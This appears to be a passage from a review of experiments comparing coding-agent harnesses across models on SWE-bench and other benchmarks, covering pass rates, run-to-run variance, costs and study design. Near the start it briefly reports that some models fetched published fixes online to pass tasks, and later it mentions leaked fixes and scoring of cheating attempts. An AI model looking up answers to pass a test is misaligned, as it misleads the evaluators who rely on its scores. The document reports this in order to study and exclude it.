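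Liu and Han drew two sets of tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The hard set has the 45 tasks that annotators expected would take at least an hour. The larger set has 447 others, of which 445 could be scored by the tests. All seven models attempted the hard set: Claude Opus 5.5, GLM-5.3-Flash, HY4-Preview, two DeepSeek models and two small Qwen models. Opus 5.5, the newer DeepSeek model and both Qwen models also attempted the larger set.

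Each attempt could take up to 300 steps, where a step is one call to the model. Most other settings stayed at each harness's defaults, because the aim was to compare the products people use.

The agents had no internet access. In early runs that allowed it, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Those attempts passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for attempts that never used the network. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded all of these results because they would partly have measured how easily each harness let a model look up the answer.

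OpenCode normally downloads its search program the first time the program is needed. Because the internet was blocked, Liu and Han installed it in advance. Without it, OpenCode scored 11 points lower on the hard set with one of the Qwen models. That difference could be chance, but an installation problem like this might be mistaken for a weakness in the harness.

### Pass rates

Each number below is how many of the 45 hard tasks the agent passed in one run.

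| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |

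Each harness has the best average on two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, Claude Code is 0.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent and 1.5 ahead of OpenCode, but neither lead is distinguishable from zero. The HY4-Preview results show why the reruns matter. Mini-SWE-agent beat OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, in the first run, but all three harnesses passed 24 tasks in the second.

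On the larger set, the pass rates were:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

A comparison may find no significant difference because it has too few tasks. The larger set has enough tasks that, for eight of the twelve pairs of harnesses (three pairs for each of four models), the 90% confidence interval excludes any difference above 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code, a commercial product, scored only 0.2 points higher than the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

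With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, and the gap was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. Over both runs, the gap is 1.8 points and no longer significant. An evaluator who had made only the second run could reasonably have reported a harness effect.

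Opus 5.5 is the most relevant model for people who use Claude Code as Anthropic sells it. Other companies' models reach Claude Code through a compatibility layer, which might hold them back. Opus 5.5 used Anthropic's own interface in all three harnesses, so any advantage of Claude Code that the layer masked should appear here. On the 391 tasks that Opus 5.5 completed in every harness, Claude Code passed 372, OpenCode 365 and mini-SWE-agent 364. The result was the same in all three harnesses on 373 tasks, so the differences come from the other 18. Claude Code's lead of about 2 points isn't significant after correction, but it could be real, and the intervals include leads of up to 4 points. A much bigger lead was hardly possible, since Opus 5.5 already passed 93% of these tasks in the weakest harness.

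A model's maker doesn't necessarily provide the best harness for it either. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek's command-line agent passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks, the same number as Claude Code did in its first run.

### Flips in harness swaps and reruns

Two harnesses could have the same pass rate and still solve different tasks, so Liu and Han counted flips, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the hard set, the median rerun flipped 13% of tasks, or about six of the 45. The median harness swap also flipped 13%, and the median model swap flipped 26%. On the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, harness swaps flipped 7% to 8% of tasks and reruns flipped 6% to 8%.

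A flip rate is easy to misread without the rerun figure. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two harnesses on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Choosing the best of the tested harnesses for each task in hindsight would have raised the score to 100%. Differences in the harnesses' strengths may explain part of that gain, but some of it would probably appear from rerunning a single harness, since several runs solve more tasks between them than any one run does, as the early SWE-agent runs showed.

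The agents also edited much the same files whichever harness they ran in. Liu and Han divided the number of files that both attempts at a task had edited by the number that either had edited, so identical choices give 1. The average was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 for harness swaps and 0.74 for model swaps. Most of these fixes touch only one file, which leaves little room for the averages to differ. Even so, the drop from reruns to model swaps is statistically clear, though the drop to harness swaps isn't.

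A harness that is reliably better at certain tasks should win the same ones again in a rerun. Liu and Han checked this for the two Qwen models, using tasks on which a pair of harnesses disagreed in both runs. The same harness won both times in five of the 12 cases, and the winner changed in the other seven. This test is rather weak, though. When they compared the two models the same way, the same model won twice in 10 of 15 cases, which could also be chance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a statistical analysis of agent leaderboards, estimates that the variation from particular harnesses suiting particular tasks is larger than the average difference between harnesses. Harnesses may therefore have small advantages on particular tasks that can't be detected with 45 tasks and two runs.

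The flips also limit how small a difference each task set can detect. With about six disagreements on the hard set, even a six-to-none split is barely significant. A true difference of 13 points would be detected only about half the time, and no difference, however large, would have the usual 80% chance of being detected. With 445 tasks, a single run of each harness has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. The hard set therefore provides little evidence about any one model, and the evidence that harnesses matter little comes mainly from the larger set and the averages over models.

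Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, found the same problem by repeating one task. They asked three agents, each with two models, to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

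### Where the harness did change the pass rate

The clearest harness effect in Liu and Han's data is OpenCode's score with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, which is 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses' scores. The probable cause is OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens per response, which Qwen sometimes reached while it was still reasoning. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue after a response is cut off. In 34 attempts the cut-off response was the last step, and 33 of those attempts failed, nearly all without any change to the code. Responses were also cut off in 52 Claude Code attempts, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and 69% of those attempts passed.

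OpenCode passed about 76% of its attempts without a cut. If the 34 attempts had passed at that rate, it would have gained about 25 tasks, or 5.6 points, which is most of the deficit. With the cap raised to 131,000 tokens, passes on the 73 tasks where OpenCode had hit the cap rose from 86 in 146 attempts to 99, although a gain this large could be chance (p = 0.076).

Adding Claude Code's prompt to continue raised OpenCode's pass rate on 41 affected tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%, which isn't statistically significant. But this second experiment had little chance of showing an effect, because the prompt was needed in only 15% of the new attempts. Whether a response reaches the cap seems to be largely luck. The cut-offs are therefore a likely but unproven explanation. Liu and Han ruled out another explanation, OpenCode's shorter time limit on the hard set, because giving OpenCode as long as Claude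 Code barely changed the number of passes.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode leads mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. OpenCode passed 27 tasks in both runs, so a single lucky run doesn't explain the lead. But on the larger set, the same two configurations are less than 2 points apart. The 14-point lead is also the largest of 21 differences on the hard set, and the largest of many noisy differences usually overstates the true effect. Liu and Han don't identify a cause, but how OpenCode compared with the other two harnesses varied across the seven models more than chance would easily explain, so a harness that does well with one model may do badly with another.

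Turning off the reasoning that a model writes before it answers also had mixed effects. On the hard set, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose 2 in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. Only the drop is significant, by a narrow margin.

Mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, and with Qwen3.8-27B, 11 of its 45 attempts in one run ended because the conversation no longer fitted in the context window. The model would probably have failed most of those 11 tasks anyway, since the other two harnesses passed only three of them between them.

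### Removing tools from Claude Code

Liu and Han also changed Claude Code itself while keeping the model, Claude Opus 5, and the 45 hard tasks the same.

| Version of Claude Code | Tasks passed | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, three runs | 36, 35, 35 | $1.83, $1.51, $1.60 |
| Without its file-editing tools, two runs | 36, 37 | $1.42, $1.63 |
| Without the shell | 34 | $1.86 |
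| Release from September 2025 | 34 | $0.73 |

Without the editing tools, the model changed files through shell commands and did just as well. This fits the results for mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell. The result without a shell is more surprising. The agent could no longer run tests or any other program, yet it passed only one or two fewer tasks than before.

The year-old release cost less than half as much, mainly because it doesn't turn on extended reasoning by default. A year of development had no detectable effect on the pass rate, but a test with 45 tasks would miss most improvements smaller than 13 points. These tasks also have published fixes that may have been in Opus 5's training data, and a model that has memorized a fix needs little help from its tools.

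### What makes one harness cost more

Every call resends the whole conversation, so the amount of text an attempt uses depends on the fixed text in each call, how much each step adds to the history, and the number of steps.

The fixed text consists of the system prompt and the tool descriptions. Liu and Han report that it takes up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The count varies with the release, the tools enabled and how the model divides text into tokens. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) reports 16,000 to 20,300 tokens for Claude Code and 1,100 to 1,600 for pi. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports about 12,800 for a newer release of Claude Code and 11,400 for Codex CLI.

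If the fixed text has P tokens and every step adds g tokens to the history, then N steps send a total of

N × P + g × N(N − 1)/2

Because of the second term, a few dozen extra steps in a long session can outweigh the savings from a much shorter system prompt, as happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard set. The step counts and growth rates below are from Liu and Han, and the totals are calculated from the formula.

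| Harness | Steps | Added per step | Fixed text in total | History in total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 104 | 1,308 tokens | 1.7 million | 7.0 million | 8.7 million |
| mini-SWE-agent | 141 | 1,037 tokens | 0.1 million | 10.2 million | 10.3 million |
| OpenCode | 88 | 1,116 tokens | 0.6 million | 4.3 million | 4.9 million |

These calculations are rough because they use typical values and ignore how much unusually long attempts add to the total. But they explain why mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with this model, even though it sends by far the least fixed text. It used about 1.6 million fewer tokens than Claude Code on fixed text, but its longer history added twice that many.

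The result was reversed with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code took 88 steps, slightly more than mini-SWE-agent's 80, and its average call contained 75,000 tokens, compared with 46,000 in mini-SWE-agent. The fixed text accounts for a little over half of the difference in tokens per call. Most of the rest comes from the conversation history, where Claude Code keeps more of what the model has written, apparently including its reasoning. OpenCode was cheaper than both because it took only 55 steps and sent 35,000 tokens per call. An average attempt therefore sent about 6.6 million tokens in Claude Code, 3.7 million in mini-SWE-agent and 1.9 million in OpenCode.

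These were the average costs per attempt, in yuan except for Opus 5.5. Where there are two figures, they are for the first run and its rerun.

| Model and task set | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard | 0.97, 1.06 | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.56, 0.52 | 3.2, 4.0 |
| HY4-Preview, hard | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.86, 2.42 | 2.41, 1.63 | 1.7, 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
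| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hard | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard | $0.39 | $0.42 | $0.39 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | 0.148 | 0.143 | 0.147 | 1.03 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, the extra spending in Claude Code produced no detectable improvement over OpenCode. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode passed 36, but Claude Code cost about three times as much per solved task.

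The ratio is close to 1 when the differences cancel out. On the larger set with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent again sent the least fixed text, but in its first run the model wrote a median of 9,900 tokens per attempt, compared with 6,400 in Claude Code. Written tokens cost more than tokens the model reads, so the extra writing probably offset the savings from sending less fixed text.

The same figures show how an output limit can create a difference between harnesses. Without a limit, all three scored about 83% in that run. Liu and Han then counted every attempt with more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure. Claude Code's score fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-SWE-agent's to 33.7%. They applied the limit after the runs, and agents that knew about it might have worked differently.

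Providers charge less for input they read from a cache, and the discount varies widely. GLM's vendor charges 29% of the normal input price for cached input, and DeepSeek charges 3%. But when Liu and Han priced each model's tokens at the other vendor's rates, the order of the harnesses stayed the same, so differences in discounts aren't the main reason for the cost ratios.

A cache that doesn't work properly can affect cost far more. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job, on the same model and service, cost $0.08 in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because the service read much less of Claude Code's text from its cache. This can happen, according to Anthropic's documentation, when a gateway between Claude Code and the model removes the markers that control caching. The user then pays the full input price for the whole history on every call. Anyone running Claude Code with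 another company's model should check how much of the input is billed as cached before attributing the cost to the harness.

### The harness experiment in SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. They tested three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, pi and OpenCode, with one counted attempt at each task.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | pi | OpenCode |
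|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between harnesses is significant, and it is 1.7 points. Inkling scored about 6 points lower in pi than in mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode, and both differences are significant. As in Liu and Han's study, the harness mattered for one pairing of model and harness, and this could not have been predicted from the other two models' results.

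Dan and colleagues also split the variance, a measure of how much the pass-or-fail results differ, by source. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3%, and the particular pairing of model and harness for another 0.4%. These factors did not explain the remaining 65%.

The harness accounts for only 0.3% of the variance, but variance is based on squared differences, which makes small effects look even smaller. Averaged over the three models, the pass rates are 94.3% in mini-SWE-agent, 92.2% in pi and 95.2% in OpenCode. The variance of these averages is about 1.6 squared points, or 0.3% of the variance of the individual results, which is about 573 when each result is counted as 0 or 100. That 0.3% therefore corresponds to a gap of 3 points between the highest and lowest averages, although nearly all of this gap comes from Inkling in pi. By the same calculation, the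 model's 2.7% corresponds to a gap of about 8.5 points between Kimi K3 and Inkling. A wider choice of models would have raised the model's share.

Dan and colleagues describe the remaining 65% as variation between runs. But they tried each combination only once, so they can't separate chance from the effect of some tasks suiting a certain model or harness. Repeating all nine configurations would let them tell the two apart.

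Token use again depended on the pairing of model and harness. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses. How an agent worked predicted its success better than the harness did. With harness, language and length of run held constant, attempts in which the agent ran tests after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. This seems to conflict with Opus 5's good results without a shell, but the reason may be that agents are more likely to run final tests when the work is already going well.

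### Models and work outside these experiments

Most of this evidence concerns repairs and additions to existing projects. Liu and Han also tested two other kinds of work with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, no two harnesses differed by more than 2 points. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. Neither study had agents build large programs from scratch, a task that may take an agent hours and where how the harness handles a long history could matter more.

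Neither study ran Cursor, Gemini CLI or Codex CLI in its harness comparison, and neither included a GPT or Gemini model. This is a serious gap, because the roughly 20-point spread Lu and colleagues found on ProjDevBench was for GPT-5.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) provides some newer evidence on GPT models, though not on programming. It tested 12 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each configuration attempted every task three times at each of three effort levels. The harnesses' average scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, while the models' ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. But some models did much worse in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4% there and between 62.4% and 65.3% in the other four harnesses, and GPT-6.1 Sol's score dropped even more. Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, scored higher in Claude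 Code than in any other harness.

Pairing Claude Code with a GPT model therefore seems to be a real disadvantage on at least some work, and the compatibility layer may be part of the reason. Liu and Han's check with Opus 5.5 can't rule out the layer as a cause, because Opus 5.5 didn't use it. Running GPT-6 Astra at least twice in each of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, on projects built from scratch, would show whether anything like the 20-point spread remains.

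## Harness comparisons that report larger differences

In Liu and Han's experiments, switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same harness, and Cuadron and Gupta found no harness that measurably improved on mini-SWE-agent. Other researchers have kept the model fixed and reported gaps of more than 20 points between harnesses. Most of the largest gaps involve a harness that was not designed for programming. When evaluators run one model in several commercial coding agents, the differences are usually much smaller.

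### Five general-purpose agents on SWE-bench tasks

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the general-purpose assistant OpenClaw and four similar agents. The benchmark has 350 tasks from 43 projects in eight languages and uses SWE-bench's grading. Every harness got the same task prompt, one hour per task and one attempt. The costs below are calculated from the study's totals.

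| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | Minutes per task, Qwen | Cost per solved task, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% | 66.0% | 10.6 | $0.31 |
| Hermes Agent | 71.1% | 62.6% | 10.6 | $0.47 |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | 58.3% | 7.1 | $0.24 |
| NanoBot | 60.9% | 47.4% | 9.4 | $0.80 |
| GenericAgent | 63.1% | 38.6% | 5.4 | $0.11 |

With Qwen, OpenClaw and GenericAgent are 27.4 points apart. That gap of 96 tasks is far too large to be chance, even with single runs. But a rerun could reverse the smaller leads, such as OpenClaw's eight-task lead over Hermes Agent with GLM 5.1.

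GenericAgent stopped after about five minutes on average, so the one-hour limit doesn't explain its low score. It wrote roughly 8,000 tokens per task, compared with 21,000 in OpenClaw. When an agent stops is partly controlled by its harness, so this is a real harness effect, but a user might be able to fix much of it by telling the agent to keep going. GenericAgent also cost the least per solved task.

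Zheng and colleagues compare the 27.4-point spread between harnesses with a 29.4-point spread between nine models run in OpenClaw. The comparison isn't fair, because the harness figure comes from Qwen, the weaker of the two models, and the spread with GLM 5.1 is 12.5 points. Each spread also depends on its lowest score. Without NanoBot and GenericAgent, the harnesses differ by 3.1 points with GLM 5.1 and 7.7 with Qwen.

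Leaked answers could also have affected the comparison. Some containers held later versions of the project, including the real fix. Removing those versions lowered Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate on the 300 non-Python tasks by 8 points and GPT-5.5's by about 1 point or less. The results in the table come from the cleaned containers. But the paper's main text mentions blocking online lookups only for a separate test of a simpler setup, so a harness that made web searches easy may have had an advantage.

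### How a different adapter raised OpenClaw from 19% to 73%

That separate test produced the largest difference in the study. OpenClaw normally reports its work in a message, but SWE-bench needs a patch. An adapter, software between the harness and the benchmark, has to turn the message into a patch. Zheng and colleagues compared two adapters using the same harness, model (GLM 5.1) and 350 tasks.

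With the simple adapter, the model had to write the patch as text in its final reply. A patch in this format has to give exact line numbers and surrounding lines, and a small slip makes it unusable. The grader couldn't apply 69.1% of these patches, and OpenClaw solved 67 tasks, or 19.1%. With the full adapter, the agent edited the files directly and the benchmark's software generated the patch. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches failed to apply, and OpenClaw solved 257 tasks, or 73.4%.

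About 108 of the simple adapter's patches could be applied, and 67 of those (62%) passed. If the unusable patches had passed at the same rate, OpenClaw would have scored about 62% instead of 19%. The patch format therefore probably accounts for most of the 54-point difference. The rest could come from other changes in the full adapter, or from the usable patches being for easier tasks.

An evaluator who had tried only the simple adapter might have concluded that OpenClaw was very bad at programming. *When Agents Fail* (2026) proposes recording whether a run ended properly and delivered work the grader could use, and recording separately whether it solved the task. Recording delivery separately would make a 69% failure rate obvious. If the same fault affected perhaps 5% of attempts in one harness, it would look just like a harness effect in an ordinary table of pass rates.

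### Harness-Bench and the reversed ranking

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran six harnesses with eight models on 106 tasks, once each. Only 22 of the tasks are software engineering. The others include data analysis, office documents and server operations. In one programming task, the agent gets a Python program with several layers of bugs. It must fix only the currently visible bug, run the program and stop. The next bug appears only after the fix passes.

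The score of an attempt is

score = security × completion × process

Security is 0 if the agent broke an explicit security or permission rule and 1 otherwise. Completion measures the quality of the result. Process is the average of three ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, for how well the agent handled errors, chose tools and stayed consistent with the files and instructions. An agent that breaks no rule and earns 0.9 for completion and 0.8 for process scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

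Averaged over the eight models, NanoBot scored 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4, a difference of 23.8 points. Each average covers 848 attempts, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. The model acting as judge isn't a plausible explanation either, because completion scores alone differ by 21.6 points (81.6 against 60.0). All tasks ran offline, so no agent could look up an answer.

But the ranking contradicts the one in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. Yao and colleagues ranked the four harnesses that appear in both studies, from best to worst, as NanoBot, Hermes Agent, ZeroClaw and OpenClaw. Zheng and colleagues found the same order but with NanoBot and OpenClaw swapped, and this held for both of their models.

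The different tasks may be one reason, although software engineering was among the areas where the harnesses in *Harness-Bench* differed most. The way each team connected the harnesses may be another. Zheng and colleagues designed their adapter largely to get OpenClaw to work with SWE-bench. Yao and colleagues kept each harness's default settings and enabled only the tools and permissions the tasks required, which may suit a lightweight harness better than one built around plugins. Among the failed attempts, 36.4% broke a rule about the form of the output, for instance with malformed JSON, and 11.1% never produced the required file. Running OpenClaw and NanoBot with each team's setup on the other team's tasks would show which explanation is right. Until then, neither study is good evidence that one of these harnesses is better in general.

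Both studies report that a poor harness hurts a stronger model's performance less. In *Harness-Bench*, the models with the highest average scores also varied least between harnesses. That would help explain why Opus 5.5's results were so similar across Liu and Han's three harnesses.

*Harness-Bench* also includes Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, which scored 80.4. NanoBot with the same model scored slightly higher, so a specialised coding agent had no clear advantage on this mixture of tasks.

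### The claim that the harness matters more than the model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest version of the argument, claiming that on long tasks, with models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. The paper argues that the model sees only what the harness puts in its context, so even a better model, which makes fewer errors, can't recover from an error the harness doesn't report.

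To test this, they built three harnesses and ran three models in each on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal harness had no compaction and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved one added compaction and retries. The full one also checked the agent's work at every step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Each score is an average of two runs.

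| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

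The harness effect in this table looks real, since all three models improved at both steps. The ratio of 7.8 is much less informative, because Zhang and colleagues picked models that were close together on a public leaderboard and designed the harnesses to be very different. The differences between the models may also be noise. Bjarnason and colleagues' typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 for an average of two runs. Three equally good models would then differ by about 4 points from best to worst, which is roughly what the table shows. The changes in the models' ranking from one harness to another could be noise as well.

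Zhang and colleagues say that an experiment could refute their claim by varying both the model and the harness and finding more variance between models. The harness experiment in SWE-Bench Pro V2 comes close, because the model accounted for more of the variance than the harness did. But most of the model's share came from Inkling, which Zhang and colleagues might not accept as comparable with the other two models.

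Other sources also report large differences. The most striking come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of SWE-bench tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a generalist harness, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, but the comparison is again between a coding harness and a general-purpose one.

Another of their examples comes from the original SWE-Bench Pro, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale AI's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, lists a second result for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Augment, which makes the coding agent Auggie, ran Opus 4.5 in three harnesses under one setup and got 49.75% in Claude Code, 50.21% in Cursor and 51.80% in Auggie. The two Claude Code results differ by almost 6 points, while the three harnesses that Augment tested differ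 by 2, or 15 tasks out of 731. The two evaluations could have differed in the version of Claude Code, the limits and access to published fixes. Augment also has an interest in Auggie coming first, though Auggie led Cursor by only 12 tasks.

### Different harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0

Claude Opus 4.5's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differ by a similar amount between harnesses. According to Vats and Golev, the benchmark's paper reports 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, a difference of about five tasks out of 89. Some tasks in version 2.0 were faulty, and repairing them raised Claude Code's score with Opus 4.6 by about twice this difference. If the faults affected one harness more than the other, they could have caused some or all of the difference.

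The lower-scoring harness used 256.9 million input tokens and the higher-scoring one 3.9 million, a ratio of about 65. If each total covers the usual 445 attempts, the higher-scoring harness averaged under 9,000 input tokens per attempt, which is hardly possible for an agent that resends its whole conversation at every step. The smaller total probably leaves out tokens that the provider read from its cache, in which case the ratio is a poor measure of how much work the agents did.

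GPT-5's score on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard varied more, from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex CLI, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems. This adds to the evidence from ProjDevBench that GPT-5 is unusually sensitive to its harness. The survey treats the leaderboard as observational data because nobody assigned models to harnesses under controlled conditions. Speed may also explain part of the gap, as it explained most of Codex CLI's lead with GPT-5.4 in Buchanan and colleagues' experiment.

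### A 40-fold difference in tokens

For their own comparison, Vats and Golev drew 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a separate and larger set of terminal tasks. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in the open-source harnesses Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands developer kit, making 300 attempts in total, each with a 15-minute limit.

| Harness | Pass rate, Qwen | Pass rate, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
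|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The largest gap in pass rates, 8 points between Goose and the other two harnesses when all three run MiniMax, is about as large as chance alone could produce. In the paper's breakdown of failures, four of the six pairings have one or two fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points. Tokens per solved task differ by a factor of about 40.

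Vats and Golev acknowledge that Goose reports only total tokens, without separating input from output, but they consider the ratio robust because it uses totals. However, Goose's total almost certainly leaves out most of the text it sent repeatedly. In their Qwen runs, Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks, so 28,142 tokens per solved task comes to about 13,500 per attempt. Attempts averaged 18 turns, or about 750 tokens per turn. Even mini-SWE-agent's fixed text is longer than that, before any of the conversation is added.

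OpenCode and OpenHands report tokens in the same format, so comparing them is safer. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax. These ratios are in line with most of Liu and Han's cost differences. Even a correct token ratio wouldn't equal the cost ratio, because providers charge less for cached text.

Vats and Golev also sorted the failures into categories and found that each harness had a typical pattern of failures with both models. In each pairing, one attempt failed because of an infrastructure error.

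| Harness and model | Reasoning failure | Accepted a wrong solution | Hung or ran out of time or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose, Qwen | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Goose, MiniMax | 15 | 0 | 17 |
| OpenCode, Qwen | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenCode, MiniMax | 16 | 0 | 11 |
| OpenHands, Qwen | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax | 1 | 8 | 19 |

OpenHands clearly differs from the other two. Its agents often kept working until they reached a limit, or finished with a solution that looked right but wasn't. A developer would have to check such a solution more carefully than a report that the agent is stuck. Vats and Golev's distinction between Goose and OpenCode is weaker, since both failed mainly in their reasoning. The harnesses' different limits also affected the failure categories. Goose and OpenHands had to stop after 40 turns, but OpenCode has no such setting in the evaluation software, so its long attempts could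 only run out of time or hang.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex CLI

In February, METR (2026) compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex CLI. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. Critics had suspected that METR's simple harnesses made models look weaker than they were in commercial products.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex CLI and in Triframe, which has several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them before each step. METR then resampled the results to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex CLI beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may be somewhat better for GPT-5, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

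METR checked more carefully than most evaluators for causes other than the harness. It read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial harnesses did much worse, found that the grading software had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and regraded them. It also suspected that Claude Code needed more than its budget of 8 million tokens, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the preliminary result.

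The commercial harnesses were still at some disadvantage. Claude Code and Codex CLI are both designed for use with a person present, and GPT-5 in Codex CLI often ended its work by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. METR suggests that better prompting against giving up early might also help both. In addition, METR compared each with whichever of its own harnesses had done better with the same model in preliminary measurements.

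METR's result also has wide margins. METR used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version trained for Codex CLI, and says only that the trained version probably wouldn't more than double the time horizon. A much smaller advantage would still matter to a user. The result rules out a commercial harness greatly increasing what these models can do on their own, but it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

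### The Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index

Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* ranks commercial agents on an index that is now at version 2.1. The index is the plain average of three scores:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0, with 132 tasks graded against maintainers' standards
- Terminal-Bench 4.1, with 66 terminal tasks
- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, with 124 questions about existing code

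Every agent attempts each task three times. The index weights its three parts equally, so one terminal task affects it twice as much as one FrontierCode task. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for an attempt in which the agent cheated. When a provider refuses a task on safety grounds, another model, such as Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, sometimes finishes the attempt, so a few attempts listed under one model involve two.

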